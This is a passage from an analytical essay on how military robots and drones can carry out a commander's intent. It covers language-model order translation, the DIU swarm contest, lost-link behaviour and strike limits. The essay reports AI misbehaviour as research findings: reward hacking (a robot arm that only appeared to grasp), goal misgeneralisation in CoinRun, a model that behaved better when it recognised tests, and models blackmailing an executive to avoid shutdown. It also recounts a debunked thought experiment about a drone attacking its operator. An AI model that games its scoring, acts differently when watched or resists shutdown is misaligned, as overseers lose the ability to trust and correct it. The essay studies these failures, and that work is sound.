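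An early military example was COA-GPT (2024), by Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory. "COA" stands for "course of action". A user described a mission in text and images, and a language model drafted plans for the user to review and approve. In a military version of the computer game *StarCraft II*, the system produced sound plans faster than programs that learned by trial and error. This mainly tested planning, since success in the game does not show whether a plan matches what a particular commander wanted.

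In the 2026 drone-defence simulation by Ullah and colleagues, a one-sentence warning about disguised intruders largely restored the stronger model's performance. A formal language could have expressed that warning only if its designers had already included a term for disguised drones. But the model typically took several seconds to answer, which is fast enough to plan a mission but much too slow to avoid a collision. System designers therefore have good reason to leave the fourth step to simpler and faster software.

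Language models can preserve reasons and qualifications that the other two approaches drop, including the captain's "for now". They also fill gaps with guesses, and the plan does not distinguish these from instructions unless the designers require guesses to be labelled. If the captain does not mention a stopping condition, the model may add a sensible one, and she may never find out.

### A contest for commanding drones in plain language

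In January 2026 DIU, the Pentagon unit that brings in commercial technology, launched a contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for software called an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (DIU, 2026). The contest is worth up to $100 million. The software has to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by many kinds of vehicle. In effect, it would take over much of the swarm operator's job.

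Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, wanted people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". This list closely resembles the encoding of the bridge. It omits purpose, the part of the captain's intent the lieutenant needed when the column turned away, although a well-chosen effect could cover some of it.

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* described a six-month contest with five phases, from software development to real-world testing. Companies that failed a round were to drop out. Google's entry was successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

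OpenAI partnered with two of the selected defence companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. However, translating a command can still affect targeting. If a commander says "clear the far bank", the translation determines whether the drones are told to search the bank or to attack whoever is on it. A person or another program may still have to approve each target, but would be working from the translated order.

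No results were public by late November. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported on 19 November that the programme had advanced and the department would release the results when the contest ended. That was ten months after the launch, so the contest had evidently overrun its six-month schedule. No one has yet published how often any entrant's software translated an order correctly.

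Even good results might not show whether the software captured the commander's intent. Judges can easily see whether drones go where a commander sends them. To test whether the software captured his intent, they would have to introduce unexpected events that made the plan useless, as Shattuck and Woods did with their four battalions, and then ask the commander whether the drones did what he would have wanted.

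### Repeating back, asking and rehearsing

A commander could catch many translation errors before the robot leaves if it read the order back in different words and included the consequences. For instance, the read-back might state that the robot will wait at the bridge until 20 trucks have crossed, even if some never arrive, which she would probably correct immediately. Repeating her own words would show only that the robot had recorded them.

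*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such an exchange with a fictional robot that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander gives the order aloud, and the robot offers three routes, from fast and exposed to slow and well hidden. The commander picks the middle one, puts concealment ahead of speed, and asks to be told about any deviation that adds more than 5 percent to the expected travel time. The robot then repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints.

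Even this careful order is ambiguous, because the 5 percent could apply to the whole journey or to each deviation. If it applies to each deviation, the robot could make five detours that each add 4 percent and arrive 22 percent late without notifying anyone. A read-back that gave the latest possible arrival time would reveal the difference, whereas one that only repeated "5 percent" would not.

The robot can also ask questions, but asking about everything could take the commander as long as programming it herself. A simple rule is to ask when the expected time lost to a misreading, (1 − q)L, is greater than the time the question takes, t. Here q is the probability that the robot's preferred reading is right, and L is the time lost if it is wrong. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure, a mistake would waste two hours, and the question takes a minute. The expected loss is 12 minutes, so the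 robot should ask. If every plausible reading leads to the same actions, L is zero and there is no reason to ask.

The rule works only if q is accurate, and an overconfident model will request clarification too rarely. Designers can get a rough warning by having the model interpret the same order several times and comparing the plans. Differences between the plans suggest the order is ambiguous. If the plans agree, the order may be clear, or the model may be making the same mistake every time.

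A third method is to show the commander what is likely to happen. Because C2SIM connects command systems to simulators, she could send an order to a simulated robot before sending it to the real one. If the simulation included breakdowns, some runs would show the robot still at the bridge long after the last truck had crossed. If each run had a 10 percent chance of including a breakdown, there would be a 96 percent chance of seeing the problem in at least one of 30 runs. She would not have time to watch all 30, so the software would need to pick out the ones that ended differently. But if the simulation's designers also assumed that every truck would arrive, no run would reveal the problem.

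There is little direct evidence that these methods prevent mistakes. The robot ambulance is fictional, and Tambwekar and colleagues did not let users revise a strategy over several rounds, leaving that to future work. The closest evidence comes from Shattuck and Woods's experiment with people, in which briefing orders back did not guarantee a shared understanding. Every group briefed orders back, so the experiment cannot show whether doing so helped.

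The content of the message probably matters too. In the experiments with identification aids, a warning seemed to help people only when they could use it to adjust their decisions. By the same reasoning, it would help the captain more to hear that the robot has taken "the column" to mean 20 trucks than to hear that it is 90 percent sure of its orders, because she can correct the interpretation if it is wrong.

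Confirmation can also become routine. A commander who has approved fifty correct read-backs may not read the fifty-first, much as Patriot crews came to accept the labels on their screens. It would help to keep read-backs short by including only the points the machine had to guess and those where another interpretation would change what it did.

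## When a machine follows the order but defeats its purpose

A commander can correct a machine that reads her order back wrongly, but she has a harder problem if it repeats the order correctly and then defeats its purpose. A system is misaligned when it pursues an objective other than the one its users intended. This can result from a bad translation of an order or from the way developers train the machine.

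### Three kinds of failure

In an invented example, an army trains an armed robot to escort supply convoys. The commander wants the trucks to arrive with their loads. The robot drives and shoots well, but it could still fail her in three ways:

- It misunderstands the instruction. She says, "Keep the road clear for the convoy," meaning clear of the enemy. The robot takes this to mean clear of everything and pushes a friendly ambulance into a ditch.
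- It satisfies a faulty measure of success. In training, developers scored the robot by how rarely it detected an enemy near the trucks. It learned to point its sensors at empty ground. Engineers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.
- It has learned a different goal. Developers scored it correctly, by how many trucks arrived, but in every exercise the convoy stayed with its lead truck. The robot learned to guard the lead truck. In war that truck breaks down, and the robot stays with it while the others drive on unprotected. The technical name is goal misgeneralisation.

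| Failure | Where the error lies | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood instruction | The order as the robot stored it | Ask beforehand what it will do about a friendly ambulance on the road |
| Faulty measure | The developers' scoring | Hide soldiers playing the enemy beside the road and compare their positions with the robot's log |
| Different goal | What the robot learned from correct scoring | Stop the lead truck during an exercise and send the rest on |

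A robot's score helps distinguish a faulty measure from a wrongly learned goal. The robot that watches empty ground has a faulty measure, so it keeps scoring well while the enemy destroys the convoy. The robot that stays with the lead truck guards it well but has learned the wrong goal, so it scores badly as soon as the other trucks are lost. Incompetence also produces low scores, but an incompetent robot would guard the lead truck badly too.

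Each test works only if somebody suspects the fault. Questioning a robot is a particularly weak way to detect a wrongly learned goal, because the robot may describe its mission correctly and still drive the way it was trained to.

### A robot arm and a coin

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a real case of a faulty measure. OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train programs without writing a scoring rule by hand. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that was closer to the desired behaviour. Software inferred a scoring rule from these choices, and the program practised to raise its score. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

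OpenAI reports that the method failed with a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happened. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The failure arose from the evaluators' limited view, and a commander who judges a robot by video from its own camera takes a similar risk.

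The coin experiment comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the character generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. The scoring was correct, but during training, going right had earned the same points as getting the coin.

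A careless test could have missed this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59 percent of the altered levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.5 percent. A character that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so testers need to compare a machine's success rate with the rate they would expect if it had the wrong goal.

More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's positions in training covered quite a large area. Nobody could have predicted from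 one game how much variety the other would need. The researchers also knew which feature to vary, whereas the escort robot's developers would first have to notice that the lead truck had never left its convoy.

These were small programs in simple games. They show that the failure can occur, but not how common it is in today's much larger models.

### Does misalignment differ from unreliability?

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a March working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites both experiments. It argues that misalignment poses problems that ordinary unreliability does not. An unreliable system pursues the right objective badly, while a misaligned one pursues the wrong objective, perhaps very well. The argument has five premises:

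1. Engineers train neural networks instead of writing their rules, so they cannot find out what a network will do by reading its code.
2. A network can therefore learn a wrong objective that produces correct-looking behaviour in every test.
3. Making such a system more capable may make the results worse.
4. Its errors are more likely to compound, because it keeps working towards the same wrong end and may counteract attempts to correct it.
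5. War brings friction, deception and rapid change, which may separate the learned objective from the intended one.

CNAS concludes that armed forces should treat alignment as a separate problem when they buy, test and field AI.

The premise about code is sound, but readable rules guarantee little. Patriot ran conventional software, and the Army still deployed it in the 2003 Iraq War despite a known fault.

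The coin experiment directly supports the premise about hidden errors. But an unreliable classifier can also pass every test on clear days and then fail in fog. Testing in fog would expose that classifier, but it would not expose a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. CNAS reports that in some evaluations Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, against less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness.

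When a machine has the wrong objective, whether extra capability makes things worse depends on how far that objective overlaps with the right one. Suppose a drone has learned to attack any vehicle with a hot engine, and half the vehicles it meets are friendly. If better sensors raise its hits from 10 to 20, it destroys five more friendly vehicles and five more enemy ones. This is worse overall if losing a friendly vehicle does more harm than destroying an enemy one does good. If only one vehicle in 20 is friendly, the better sensors make things worse only if losing a friendly vehicle does more than 19 times as much harm as destroying an enemy one does good. Greater capability can also reduce misalignment, for instance by helping a model understand orders. CNAS itself notes that after releasing models that were especially prone to reward hacking, OpenAI and Anthropic released more capable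 ones that misbehaved less.

Arithmetic supports the premise about compounding. A drone that strays 100 metres left or right at random on each of 100 legs will typically end up about 1,000 metres off course, while one that always strays left will end up 10,000 metres off. However, a faulty compass would have the same effect even if the drone had the right objective. Misalignment is clearly different from such a fault only if the system works against correction. CNAS's main evidence is a set of 2025 Anthropic experiments in which leading models placed in a simulated company regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. CNAS acknowledges that critics found the scenarios unrealistic and that misbehaviour had so far been less severe in real use.

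War exposes a hidden error only if it breaks the particular link on which the learned goal depends. The CoinRun character could still have reached the coin in new scenery as long as the coin stayed on the right. But an opponent has a reason to look for that link. Suppose the lead truck drops out in one exercise in 1,000. Two hundred exercises then have only an 18 percent chance of revealing the escort robot's fault. If an enemy who has noticed the robot's habit disables the lead truck in one convoy out of ten, the chance is 88 percent over just 20 convoys. This makes the premise about war plausible, but CNAS says there has been little research on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave.

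The argument is most convincing as advice about how to fix failures. Better sensors would help a robot that loses its convoy in fog, but a robot that guards the wrong truck needs different training. An army that mistakes the second problem for the first could spend a lot of money on sensors that make the robot more capable but leave it guarding the wrong truck.

### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

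CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators may make such behaviour slightly more likely, because models learn from text that contains them. One of these stories spread widely in June 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points by destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes forbade a strike, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

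The reported simulation in which an AI-powered drone attacked its operator did not take place. Hamilton, the Air Force colonel who described it, later said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* The Air Force also denied running such a simulation. In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Full Fact found no evidence for the original account and could not say where the thought experiment came from.

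The thought experiment illustrates how a scoring rule can stay faulty after repeated fixes. Suppose the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids three strikes. Obedience earns 70 points. If silence counts as permission, killing the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that to 50, so obedience scores higher again, but destroying the communications tower carries no penalty and still earns 100. The designers could instead give 10 points for each strike the drone calls off when told to. Then it would gain nothing from attacking its own side, but it might earn points by proposing targets that the operator was sure to refuse.

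The story cannot show whether a real drone would behave like this, or how often. Hamilton called the outcome plausible, but it would happen only if the software could select its operator as a target, predict that killing the operator would remove the veto, and treat the lack of a reply as permission to fire. If the drone needed explicit approval before each shot, killing the operator would stop it from earning points. The War Zone asked similar questions at the time, including why the designers would deduct points for attacks on friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks.

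In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*, legal scholars Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025) make better use of this kind of story, starting from a hypothetical discussed at a military AI conference to examine why goals are hard to specify and why simple fixes may fail. The robot arm is much better evidence that faulty measures cause trouble in practice, because that case happened.

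### Obeying the letter or acting on the purpose

A machine with the right goal still has to decide what to do when its order no longer serves that goal. The robot at the bridge will stay there after the column has left for the ford if it follows its order literally. But if it acts on what it infers the captain wants, it may do something she never authorised. The U.S. Army accepts this risk with a lieutenant, whom it has trained for years and can question afterwards.

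Useful initiative can be difficult to distinguish from disobedience. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which software reorders priorities across several levels of command. The software might be responding to new intelligence or might have misread the commander's intent, and its output would look the same either way. Each change also triggers new tasks at lower levels, so several headquarters could be acting on a misreading before anyone noticed.

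Asking the commander is usually best while the link works, because she may have information the machine lacks. But questions take up her time. If ten robots each sent her three questions an hour, and each took two minutes to answer, she would have no time for anything else. She might start approving everything unread. Richard and colleagues argue that when operators almost always approve a system's recommendations, the system is in effect making the decisions. They want armies to record how often operators reject a recommendation, and why.

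A machine could also stop. Major Benjamin Zeskind, a military lawyer, recommends in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025) that autonomous weapons attacking from the air should avoid irreversible or high-impact actions when they are uncertain. This is a strong argument for not shooting but a weaker one for ceasing to guard something, because doing nothing can also be irreversible. If the robot shuts down, saboteurs may blow up the bridge, and an enemy who discovers what makes it shut down can cause a shutdown deliberately.

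Commanders can prevent some conflicts by narrowing the task in advance. A robot that must stay within 200 metres of the bridge, leave at 6 a.m. and never fire at people has few ways to exceed its authority. Separate software can enforce these limits while the robot is working. But the limits also prevent the robot from going to the ford. The Lieber Institute essay raises the question of when restrictions would defeat the purpose of having an autonomous weapon. That point comes much sooner for a scout, which has to move as events require, than for a guard.

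The argument for letting a machine act on an order's purpose is the same as the argument for mission command, because a late decision can be worse than an imperfect one and no order covers everything. One objection is that the purpose the machine was given may be out of date. The Lieber Institute essay notes that intent may change every day and that a single sentence in a phone call may amount to a new directive, which programmers would somehow have to encode and test in time.

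Another objection is that a single grant of authority can cover decisions that few commanders would delegate on the same terms. In an example from Richard and colleagues, software proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Software with permission to reassign units could do either.

A designer can combine these approaches. The robot at the bridge might move 100 metres for a better view without asking, ask before leaving, and refuse to fire at anyone it cannot identify. Sorting actions by how easily the robot can undo them is a sensible start, but events can make an action impossible to undo. If the bridge is destroyed while the robot is away, the robot cannot go back to guarding it.

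### How to test for an understanding of intent

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, want alignment to be a condition for fielding military AI. The US military rates new technology on a nine-level readiness scale, which they think overlooks the ways AI fails. They would add five requirements. One is alignment, meaning that the system's objectives and behaviour match its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. The other four cover evidence of performance, oversight, training data and the preparation of the people who will use the system. To check alignment, testers would run the system through planned scenarios while experts tried to provoke forbidden actions. A system would get credit for recognising a situation it could not handle and either handing control to a person or switching to a safe mode.

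Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance is arguably impossible, and suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing showed no violation of certain constraints. Even after 300 scenarios without a violation, testers could be only 95 percent confident that the violation rate was below about one in 100. More importantly, counting violations does not test whether the machine understands its purpose. For example, a robot that waited all day at a bridge nobody needed would pass because it had violated no constraint.

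Surprises like those in Shattuck and Woods's experiment would expose that robot, and are most informative in pairs. In the first scenario, the robot at the bridge hears shelling and then truck engines moving away upstream. In the second, it hears the same shelling, but the trucks keep approaching. A robot that always stays put will fail the first scenario, and one that leaves whenever it hears shelling will fail the second.

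*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) applies a similar design to language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Each task has two versions with the same final goal and grading, but in one the user changes the goal during the conversation. The difference in success rates measures how much the change hurts performance. A separate set of conversations has the extra turns but no change of goal, to check whether length alone explains the drop. An army could test a machine the same way by having a commander revise her intent halfway through an exercise.

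Testers also need to know how much a machine's behaviour varies when nothing changes. If the robot leaves the bridge in 3 of 20 identical runs, then leaving in 5 of 20 after the column turns away is almost no evidence that it understood the order's purpose. Richard and colleagues recommend repeated runs with the same software, tools and stored memory to measure this variation.

Replay can help explain a change of behaviour. Testers record everything the system received during a run, then repeat the run with one item altered. If the software stops reordering its priorities when they remove an intelligence report, the report probably caused the change. If it still reorders them, a misreading of intent becomes more likely. But a recording contains only what happened the first time, so it cannot show how people or other systems would have responded to a different decision.

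The machine's own explanation is weaker evidence. *What Is Your Agent's GPA* (2025) includes a scoring guide that factors in whether an agent explicitly justified its departures from a plan. A written justification would help an investigator, but it can be persuasive even when the decision was bad. Richard and colleagues cite research in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of the language models grading it by up to 90 percent. Testers should therefore also check what the robot did at each step, including whether it crossed the railway on its way to the right place.

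No agreed standard yet exists for telling acceptable adaptation from drift away from the assigned goal. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO documents, and found that established methods assume the objective stays fixed. They ran no trials of their own, and secret programmes may have gone further.

Test results can also go out of date even if the software stays the same, because a system that stores memories may behave differently after a month in the field. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the system as tested, giving it some of the same live information, and comparing its decisions with those of the machine in use. A growing difference would show that the machine had changed, but someone who knew the commander's current intent would still have to judge whether the change was for the worse.

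## Acting on old orders when communications are lost

A robot that has lost its link keeps acting on the last version of the captain's intent it received, even if she has since changed it. If she cancels the crossing ten minutes after jamming begins, the robot has no onboard information showing that its orders are out of date. Someone therefore has to decide before the mission what the robot may do as its orders age, and for how long.

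### How one failure spreads

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. The robot at the bridge uses one radio for both friendly units' position reports and the captain's orders, so a single jammer stops both. Satellite navigation uses other frequencies, but its signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so an opponent can jam them too.

Navigation satellites also supply precise time. Some identification codes change with the clock, perhaps every second, as the designers of Mark XV intended. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million will be off by a second after about 14 hours. A robot relying on such a clock might then give outdated replies to friendly interrogators, even if its transponder works and its keys are correct.

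A machine without satellite signals can estimate its position by measuring its acceleration and calculating how far it has moved. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*at*² after time *t*. If *a* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Matching camera pictures to a stored map can correct the estimate. The robot at the bridge hardly needs this while it is parked.

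If a machine must stay within a set area, false satellite signals also shift the area it keeps to. If they move its calculated position two kilometres east, it will treat ground up to two kilometres west of the permitted area as permitted.

A damaged network can be just as misleading. If shelling destroys a relay station, the robot and a few neighbours may lose contact with the captain but not with each other. The robot still receives position reports and appears to be connected, but no new orders can reach it. It should therefore measure the age of its orders from the captain's last message, not from the last message it received from anyone.

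### How forces in Ukraine have responded

Drones reportedly caused two-thirds of Russia's daily losses, according to an article by Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer at the Army Cyber Institute, in a 2025 Modern War Institute collection. Jamming the link between drone and pilot has therefore become one of the main defences. Both sides have looked for ways around jamming, which differ in how much time passes between the last human decision and the strike.

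A pilot controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable can change his mind until impact. When a drone uses AI guidance, a person approves the target and software steers the final approach, so jamming near the target comes too late. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a trial in which seven companies' drones had to fly two kilometres and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds, and few orders go out of date in that time. The ministry reports a tenfold increase in successful AI-guided strikes since the start of the year but gives no starting figure.

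The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have had no communications link, so its operators could not have called it back. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage and that the software had been trained to find propane tanks. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it lands within a minute or two. A drone without a link that flies 40 kilometres at 25 metres per second is beyond recall for about 27 minutes, long enough for people to gather at a petrol station that was empty at launch.

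### Corbett's proposal

Corbett wants to give drones a version of commander's intent to use when jamming cuts them off. Existing autonomous drones follow a rigid mission plan, he argues, and cannot change their tasks without a person. His drone would revert to key tasks stored before launch. His fictional example is a unit that has to find important enemy equipment for its artillery to destroy:

1. The unit loads a list of enemy systems in order of importance, along with the areas where it expects to find them.
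2. The drones take off, and jamming cuts them off. The operators can no longer steer them or use their cameras and weapons.
3. Each drone switches to its key tasks and visits the areas in sequence. If satellite navigation fails as well, it tracks its own movement and maps its surroundings.
4. Recognition software searches the video for anything on the list. When it finds a match, the drone calculates the target's coordinates from its own estimated position.
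5. The drone flies back towards the place where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until the link returns.
6. It transmits the coordinates, and the operator gives it the same intent again or a new one.

Corbett says the necessary technology exists but that no single military drone has all of it. Ukraine has already put object recognition on an armed drone. Programs can extract tasks from written intent, though little of that research is military. Researchers are actively working on navigation without satellites, but Corbett knows of no work that combines it with target recognition. That gap matters more than he allows, because an error in the drone's position causes an error in the target's coordinates.

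The proposal also assumes that the preset tasks still serve the commander's purpose. Corbett considers key tasks the most useful part of intent for a machine because they are the easiest to translate. But key tasks are an optional addition to the purpose and end state, and they are the part of intent that most resembles an ordinary order.

Suppose a unit sends drones to find enemy radars in a valley because helicopters will fly up it at noon. If commanders move the flight to another valley after the drones lose contact, the drones will still search the first one, which no longer helps the helicopters. Storing the reason for the search would not help much, because nothing in the first valley would show the drones, or a human scout without a radio, that the plan had changed.

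Information can also be out of date by the time a drone flies back to report it. If a drone finds a missile launcher and flies ten kilometres back at 20 metres per second, its report arrives more than eight minutes later. By then, a launcher driving at 10 metres per second could be five kilometres from where the drone saw it.

In this scenario, however, outdated tasks do limited damage, because the drone reports to people who can check, before anyone fires, whether the radars still matter and whether friendly troops have moved in. If the key task were to destroy the target, there would be no such check. Corbett leaves such cases to existing policy on the use of force, and acknowledges that even his unarmed search would probably lead to an attack by someone else.

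### Return, wait or continue

Reverting to key tasks is only one of the things a machine can do after losing its link.

| Choice | Works best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The machine can navigate and its own side expects it | Friendly gunners may fire at it, or the enemy may follow it to its operator |
| Wait | The link will probably come back soon | The battery runs down, or the moment to act passes |
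| Continue without force | The job is to watch, carry or report | The work may no longer be useful |
| Continue with force | Only enemies can be in the area | It may kill people whom nobody wants to attack any more |

Waiting suits a parked ground robot much better than a small drone with half an hour of battery. Waiting also lets the enemy decide how long the machine does nothing. A British swarm of eight quadcopters tested in Wales has a similar weakness. Its drones found targets themselves, but a person approved the strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). If jamming began before approval, such a swarm could watch its targets but not attack them.

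The test near Bakhmut described earlier went furthest in continuing with force. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that its developers sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and that two Russian soldiers died. Such an instruction makes no exception for anyone who enters the area after the drones take off.

The Israeli technology site iHLS describes a drone swarm designed to continue to its assigned objectives even if all communications fail, with a safety system that lets commanders disarm the whole swarm instantly. The disarming signal needs a communications link, however, so commanders cannot disarm the drones after all communications fail. The drones would have to disarm themselves when they lose contact.

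Jules Hurst, in the Modern War Institute collection, would let software that identifies objects run unsupervised only if its likely mistakes do little harm compared with its benefits, if the harm is reversible, or if an operator can reduce the risk with control measures. Mistakes made while watching a road usually do little harm compared with the benefits, and the harm from waiting can often be reversed. An attack can rarely be undone, so a commander who wants to allow one has to rely heavily on control measures.

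### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

A commander can limit where and for how long a machine attacks, what kinds of target it attacks, and how many times. In the invented figures below, a drone flies over an area that friendly and civilian vehicles enter at a rate of one per hour for every ten square kilometres. It mistakes one in ten of these vehicles for enemy military vehicles, but only one in a hundred for enemy missile launchers, which have a distinctive shape. A quarter of the enemy vehicles are launchers.

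| Limits | Friendly and civilian vehicles met | Wrongful attacks expected | Enemy vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km², 5 hours, any military vehicle | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 km², 5 hours, any military vehicle | 5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10 km², 2.5 hours, any military vehicle | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 10 km², 2.5 hours, launchers only | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

Halving the area or the time halves both the wrongful attacks and the successful ones, so there is still one wrongful attack for every eight enemy vehicles. Restricting the drone to launchers improves the ratio to one for every twenty. Limits on area and time improve the ratio only when the commander chooses ground that friends and civilians avoid, or ends the mission before her knowledge of their movements is out of date.

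Limiting the number of attacks cannot prevent the first mistake, but it can prevent the same mistake from being repeated. Hurst points out that a driver who hits a pedestrian stops at once, whereas software may carry on because it does not detect the error. A drone that mistakes one truck in a friendly column of 20 for an enemy will probably mistake the other 19 as well, but the column loses only one truck if the drone must report to a person before attacking again.

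An opponent can interfere with some of these limits more easily than others. The limits on area and target type depend on navigation and target recognition, both of which an opponent can deceive. The limits on time and number of attacks need only a clock and a counter, so they should still work when navigation and recognition have failed.

### A Swedish drone and a map drawn by people

A small drone operated within such limits in a January 2026 test at a snow-covered range in Karlskoga, Sweden. Using software from Scaleout, a company that grew out of Uppsala University, it detected several objects, ranked them and attacked the highest-ranked one, an armoured engineering vehicle. Amir (2026) reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone did so within a map that people had drawn. People also set the mission's parameters and pressed the start button.

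Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the software uses a small neural network to detect missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. The software uses each vehicle's apparent size in the image to estimate its distance. A single estimate can be off by 5 percent, or 50 metres at a kilometre, but averaging many estimates reduced the error to one or two metres. A weighted formula then ranks the targets, and the drone steers towards the highest-ranked one.

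Scaleout does not give the weights, which could affect which target the drone chooses. If the formula multiplied a target's value by the software's confidence, a launcher worth 10 points identified with 50 percent confidence would score 5, while a radar worth 4 points identified with 95 percent confidence would score 3.8. The drone would then choose the launcher, the target it was more likely to have misidentified. Requiring a minimum confidence for any attack would prevent this.

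When the chosen vehicle disappears from view, the drone flies to where it last detected the vehicle and searches again. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second could be up to 300 metres from that point after 30 seconds out of sight. If another vehicle of the same type is closer, the drone may attack that one instead. This matters little on a test range, but it would matter in a war where both armies use the same trucks. None of the three vehicle types indicates allegiance, so the people who drew the map had in effect decided that everything inside it was hostile.

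The test did not show what the drone would do after losing its link. Scaleout describes a mission with no network connection, but according to InternetUA's summary of Amir's report, the drone stayed connected throughout and a standby pilot never had to step in. Scaleout also lists satellite-navigation drift among the sources of error, which suggests that the drone was using satellite signals. The setting was also milder than advertised, since Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle and not "deep in the Swedish arctic".

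Accounts of the aircraft also differ. Scaleout says it was an Airolit S1, while InternetUA names BAE Systems' ALMA. 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news outlet, describes ALMA as a project for cheap one-way attack drones. BAE's press release about the event did not mention the strike.

When the drone loses its radio link, it stores its detections and shares them once the link returns. This is sensible for reconnaissance, but in the meantime two drones may have different records of where objects are and which ones another drone has already attacked.

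### How long permission should last

Commanders can decide when authority should expire in much the same way as they decide when to fire. Let q be the chance that an order is still valid, B the value of carrying out a valid order, and C the harm of carrying out an obsolete one. Carrying out the order is worthwhile only while q is above C/(B + C). If an order has a 10 percent chance of being replaced each hour, q is 90 percent after one hour and 81 percent after two.

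| Task | Harm if the order is obsolete | Stop when q falls to | Time limit at 10% an hour | Time limit at 30% an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | A quarter of B | 20% | 15 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Attacking | 9 times B | 90% | 1 hour | 18 minutes |

A single time limit for the whole mission would therefore be either too long for attacking or too short for scouting. The right-hand column may be more realistic in a contested environment, because enemies often jam radios just before they attack, which is also when commanders change their plans.

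Nobody can measure these rates precisely, and whoever sets the time limits is judging how much harm an obsolete attack would do. An August 2026 article in Small Wars Journal points out that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, so the captain has good reason to set the limits herself rather than accept the manufacturer's default.

### Checking a new order

If a message does get through, the robot has to check that it came from the captain. Her equipment can attach a short code computed from the message and a secret key, and the robot repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the codes match, someone with the key sent the message and nobody has altered it since. An enemy who has captured her command post could also send messages that pass this check.

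Numbering the orders stops an enemy from replaying an old one, because the robot can reject any order whose number it has already passed. It also lets the robot detect missing orders. If the robot has order 41 and then receives a valid order 44, it has missed two, and one of those could have been a ceasefire. It should ask for both before using force.

A message that fails the check may still be genuine. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 messages are genuine and 50 are forged. Jamming damages a tenth of the genuine ones, so 95 of them fail the check along with all 50 forgeries. A failed message therefore has a 95/145, or 66 percent, chance of being genuine. That is far too low for an order to open fire, but it may be enough for an order to stop. If robots always obeyed stop orders that failed the check, enemies would soon forge more of them, so the robot should ask for a repeat whenever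 it can. A second copy will often pass if noise damaged the first, but every copy will fail if the robot's key has expired.

### An hour at the bridge

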